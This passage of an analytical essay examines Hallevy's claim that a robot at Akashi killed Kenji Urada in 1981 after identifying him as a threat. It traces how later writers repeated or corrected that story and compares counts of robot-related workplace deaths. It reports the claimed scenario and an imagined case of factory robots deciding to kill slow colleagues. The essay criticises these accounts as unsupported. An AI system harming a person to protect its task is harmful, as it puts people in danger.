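Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam argue that Hallevy's models miss some of the humans who might be at fault. They imagine a self-driving car that was programmed by some of a company's 2,000 programmers and built by a cheap contractor with a history of disregarding safety features. If the car kills a widow, tracing the fault to one programmer would be a huge task, and none of the three models would make the contractor liable. They add that strangers can modify open-source software after its author releases it.

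The point about hardware matters most for Urada's case because the likely faults at Akashi were almost entirely in the barrier and in how people worked around the machine, rather than in its program. Hallevy can partly answer this, since his 2015 preface names manufacturers among the possible offenders and ordinary negligence law applies to them whether or not his models mention them. But relying more on ordinary negligence reduces the need for a new theory in cases like Urada's.

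### Whether the argument needs the story to be true

If the story is only an illustration, it can be false without weakening the argument. None of the four premises refers to 1981, and the autopilot example raises the same issues whether or not anyone believes the autopilot existed. A real accident can also introduce the subject without embellishment. Melissaris (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, criminal acts, criminal responsibility*, opens with a 2015 accident at a Volkswagen factory, where a robot grabbed the worker setting it up and crushed him against a metal plate. He then asks about criminal responsibility without attributing a motive to the robot.

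But Hallevy also used the death as evidence that AI robots are already dangerous. The accident account shows that an industrial robot killed a man, but not that a machine had killed with something like awareness and purpose, the point that matters for direct liability. Without the threat account, Hallevy has no actual killing to support the third premise, only his analysis of what machines can do.

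Losing Urada's death as an example makes the reform look less urgent. Abbott and Sarch say that the argument for punishing AI depends partly on how often Hard AI Crimes happen, and that the lack of evidence that they are common is a reason not to make costly changes. A true case from 1981 would have been early evidence that such crimes happen.

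## How later writers repeated or corrected the story

Some later writers took Hallevy's version as a true account of a robot choosing to kill. Others described Urada's death as an accident, usually without mentioning that Hallevy tells it differently. A few mixed the two accounts. The version a writer gives depends largely on where they found the story.

### Reviews of Hallevy's books

Charney, writing in the *University of Toronto Faculty of Law Review* (2015), came close to questioning the example when she criticised how Hallevy describes existing robots. She credits him with being the first to set out how current criminal law could apply to AI, but objects that he never clearly states what a machine must be able to do to count as an agent. He calls such machines "strong AI" and leaves readers to piece together a definition. Without one, they cannot judge whether a factory robot from 1981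 qualifies.

Beato's review of *When Robots Kill*, *Roombas in the big house?*, also opens with a factory death, but it is Robert Williams's. Beato writes that the robot at the Ford plant had sensors that let it "see" some parts of the storage system but apparently not people. He adds that no account suggests it acted with malice or even recklessness. He still expects robots to commit crimes, and his first example is an automated shopping program that two Swiss artists had recently made.

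The trial lawyer Norm Pattis reviewed Hallevy's 2015 textbook in a blog post, *AI and the Criminal Law* (Pattis Blog). He had also read *When Robots Kill*, but his review does not mention Urada's death. He complains about confusing, unedited prose and footnotes to cases that "shed no light on the arguments", but recommends the textbook because he knows of no other systematic treatment.

### The Volkswagen death and the word "kill"

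After a 22-year-old man died at Volkswagen's plant in Baunatal, Germany, in 2015, many headlines said that a robot had killed a worker. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had called such deaths relatively common. When Popular Science asked him what he meant for its article *You Shouldn't Be Afraid Of That Killer Volkswagen Robot*, he said that industrial robots killed about one person a year in the United States alone. Such robots generally cannot tell what they are handling, so factories mark out danger zones and try to keep people out of them.

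Calo distinguished these accidents from possible accidents with future robots that show "emergent behavior", meaning useful activity that their programmers did not anticipate. He thought accidents with such robots would be less likely to involve a mistake by the victim. Urada's death was an ordinary industrial accident in this sense, but Hallevy's version makes it look much more like the kind that Calo still described as a future possibility 34 years after the death.

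Calo also worried that fear of robots could lead to deaths. He imagined a driverless car, 20 times safer than a human driver, that hits a stroller to avoid a grocery cart. He said the headline about a robot killing a baby to save groceries would set the technology back by a decade, and people would go on dying in ordinary cars.

Chrisley (2015), in *Robots can't kill you*, objected to the wording more directly and compared the Volkswagen death with the 1981 one. He preferred "worker killed in robot accident" to "robot kills worker", because a robot can kill only in the sense that a hurricane, a car or a gun can. The word "kill" is likely to make readers think of murder.

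Chrisley mainly worried that if people come to think of robots as having intentions, they may make a scapegoat of the robot and let its designers and users off too lightly. A Volkswagen spokesperson had reportedly put the accident down to human error "rather than a problem with the robot". Chrisley replied that a faulty circuit board, bad programming or a poor installation would also be human error. He accepted that in some industrial accidents nobody is to blame.

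This is a stronger objection to Hallevy's anecdote, with its missing human conduct, than to his theory, which keeps people liable alongside the machine.

### Repetitions and corrections, 2017 to 2022

Larry Alton's 2017 article for VentureBeat retells Hallevy's story and restores Urada's name. Alton writes that an "AI robot" identified Urada as a threat "for some reason". He gives no source for the passage, but its details, including the motorcycle factory, are plainly Hallevy's, and Alton discusses *When Robots Kill* later in the article. Hallevy had said that the robot was wrong about the worker, but Alton does not mention the mistake. He uses Urada's death and two deaths from 2015 to show that destructive robots are real and to ask who is responsible for what they do.

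The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes Alton's article among its 27 reports on the Volkswagen death. Anyone researching that accident there can come across the story that the robot identified Urada as a threat, with no note that other reports contradict it.

In his 2018 paper on AI and legal liability, Kingston repeats Hallevy's passage almost word for word to illustrate natural-probable-consequence liability. He cites Hallevy's 2010 article but says Hallevy quoted the example from the robotics paper by Weng, Chen and Sun. This attribution lends a robotics journal's authority to what seem to be Hallevy's own additions.

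The example also fits badly with the rest of Kingston's paper. He defines AI as any computer system that can recognise a situation and then recommend or take an action, which is so broad that calling the 1981 robot "artificially intelligent" need not mean much. He later writes that AI systems generally "cannot perform at all" in situations they were not programmed for. A factory robot that recognised an unexpected man and worked out how to get rid of him would be an exception, but Kingston does not comment on it.

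Kirschgens, Ugarte and colleagues (2018) described the death as an accident in *Robot hazards*, a paper on computer security. They wrote that the arm "failed to sense" Urada and pushed him to his death after he had apparently jumped the fence. They used the case to show how much harm a malfunctioning robot can do, then argued that robots connected to networks are also exposed to attack.

Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, gave the robot a different motive. They write that it "misinterpreted Urada's actions as an attempt to damage the arm" and reacted by knocking him into the next machine. Their paper discusses who should be liable when soldiers and AI systems work as a team. They imagine robots in a car factory that decide, "for coldly logical reasons", to kill their slow human colleagues, then present Urada's death as a somewhat similar real case.

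Walker-Munro and Assaad mention the maintenance work and the fact that the power was still on, both of which Hallevy leaves out. But in their account the robot acts to defend itself, whereas Hallevy has it protecting its mission. The change would matter in court, because a person who wrongly believes he is under attack can sometimes plead self-defence, while efficiency is no defence for killing a colleague. They also write that blame fell "squarely on the human" for breaking safety protocol, which overlooks the labour bureau's findings.

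Walker-Munro and Assaad cite page 273 of the paper by Weng, Chen and Sun. Kingston cites the same paper as "267, 273", which in American legal citation means that the article begins on page 267 and the cited passage is on page 273. If both references come from Hallevy's English footnotes, he cited only page 273, and the page range in the Turkish version was probably a translator's misunderstanding.

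*The Self-Driving Car* (McLachlan, Kyrimi and colleagues, 2022), a review of the law on self-driving cars, opens with an account of Urada's death based on UPI's report of December 1981. In this account, Urada unintentionally hit the "on" switch as he climbed the barrier, and his co-workers lacked the training to turn the robot off. The account corrects UPI's claim that he was the first person killed by a robot and does not mention Hallevy's version. The review later argues that research on self-driving cars should look beyond negligence and liability.

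### The Atlantic essay and its readers

Hallevy's version probably reached its widest audience through *Robots Are Already Killing People*, an essay in The Atlantic by the security writers Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023). They write that, according to Hallevy, a malfunctioning robot killed Urada when he went to inspect it and got in its way. They then quote the line about the "most efficient way to eliminate the threat". Hallevy's passage includes neither a malfunction nor an inspection, so they seem to have taken those details from a press report and credited them to him.

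Schneier and Ottenheimer argue for stricter safety regulation and for laws that settle who is responsible when a robot causes harm. Their models are the rules on steam boilers that followed a factory disaster in 1905 and the investigation of every airline crash. An account of the accident would have supported this argument better than the quotation, since it involves a barrier that a man could jump and workers who could not stop the machine. They conclude that AI-related deaths are no different from earlier robot accidents, but fear that robots are now moving beyond accidental killing to "deciding" to kill. The quotation conflicts with this conclusion because, if Hallevy were right, a robot had already decided to kill in 1981.

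Schneier reposted the essay on his blog as *On Robots Killing People* (Schneier on Security, 2023), and two readers challenged Hallevy's facts the same day. One, signing as Chelloveck, objected that Hallevy ascribed "thought, planning, and self-preservation" to a robot that was probably oblivious to the worker. Chelloveck thought people cannot usefully discuss the ethics of such deaths while imagining that the machines have motives.

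The other, Gerald Castaneda, looked up the passage in *When Robots Kill* and compared it with a newspaper report. In that report, Urada had put the machine on manual control and then brushed against the "on" switch. Castaneda saw "no basis whatsoever" for the idea that the robot had identified a threat, and found that only Hallevy mentioned artificial intelligence. He also reported that the book's bibliography lists about 150 books and 500 court cases without linking any of them to particular stories. This would have made the story harder to trace from the book than from the article, which had a footnote.

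Castaneda accused Hallevy of deliberately leaving out the fence and the switch because they undermined his point. Hallevy did leave them out, but Castaneda was guessing at his motive.

Castaneda also quotes passages from the book in which Hallevy applies his theory to Urada's death, which he does not seem to do in the 2010 article. Hallevy writes in the book that the factual element of homicide "appears to be met" because the robot physically caused the death, and that a programmer who designed the robot to kill the worker would be a perpetrator-through-another. Castaneda objects that homicide is by definition the killing of one human by another, so a robot cannot meet even the factual element. Hallevy could answer that this definition assumes that only humans can be offenders, which he disputes.

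Castaneda wrote that Urada caused his own death. Then, about 40 minutes after his first long comment, he read that Urada's co-workers had been unable to stop the robot. This turned his attention to the employer, and he called it "pretty damn negligent" to run a factory where nobody knew how to stop a dangerous machine.

These comments are the clearest challenge to Hallevy's facts. Legal scholars may have made the same point elsewhere, but none of the writers above who repeat the threat account questions it. A year later, Hale came closer to questioning it in IFLScience. He first gives the accident account, including the accidental switch-on, and then says that Hallevy "sensationally explains" the death. The word "sensationally" signals doubt, but Hale does not tell readers that the two accounts conflict, and he quotes most of Hallevy's passage without comment.

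### How often robots kill workers

Calo's figure of one American death a year was a rough estimate, and later counts vary with the method. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a search for "robot" in the Labor Department's online accident records, which go back to 1984, returned 43 accidents, most of them fatal. By 2017, when Occupational Health & Safety published *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center*, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, had published a higher count of deaths. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national census of fatal injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each record to confirm that a robot was involved.

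| Source | Period | Deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robot Accident Investigation* | 1984 to about 2020 | 29 | 0.8 |
| NIOSH, in Occupational Health & Safety | 1992 to 2015 | 61 | 2.5 |
| Layne | 1992 to 2017 | 41 | 1.6 |

Layne's total of 41 deaths is lower than the earlier NIOSH figure although it covers two more years, perhaps because he discarded records that mentioned a robot but where the robot played no part in the death. He thinks his search missed some cases. Schneier and Ottenheimer also call the total an underestimate, but partly because of job losses from automation, which are a different kind of harm.

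Urada's death would have been typical of Layne's cases. Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved a robot that was fixed in place, 32 involved a robot that struck the person while moving under its own power, and at least 24 happened during maintenance on the robot. Where the records describe the maintenance, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The number of deaths hardly changed, from 19 in the first half of the period to 22 in the second, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000.

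Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, still use Layne's count of 41 deaths as the national figure. They found 1,076 injury claims in Ohio, of which 85 per cent involved only medical care or at most a week off work. Yearly claims fell by about half over the period. Only one claim led to death benefits, but Layne counted six deaths in Ohio over his longer period. The claims may well miss some deaths, because the state insurance system covers only about two-thirds of Ohio's workers.

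### The case for the example

Hallevy's story does make a legal question vivid, because in a few sentences it gives readers without legal training a victim, a machine and a reason to ask who is guilty. Through it, his question reached readers of a computing paper, a study of military teams and general magazines, few of whom would have read a law journal. Had they read the accident account instead, they would more likely have asked about fences and training than about whether a machine can commit a crime.

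Like Melissaris, McLachlan and colleagues interest readers in the law without giving the robot a motive. They do this by pointing out the irony that the two men described as the first person killed by a robot both worked for companies that made motor vehicles.
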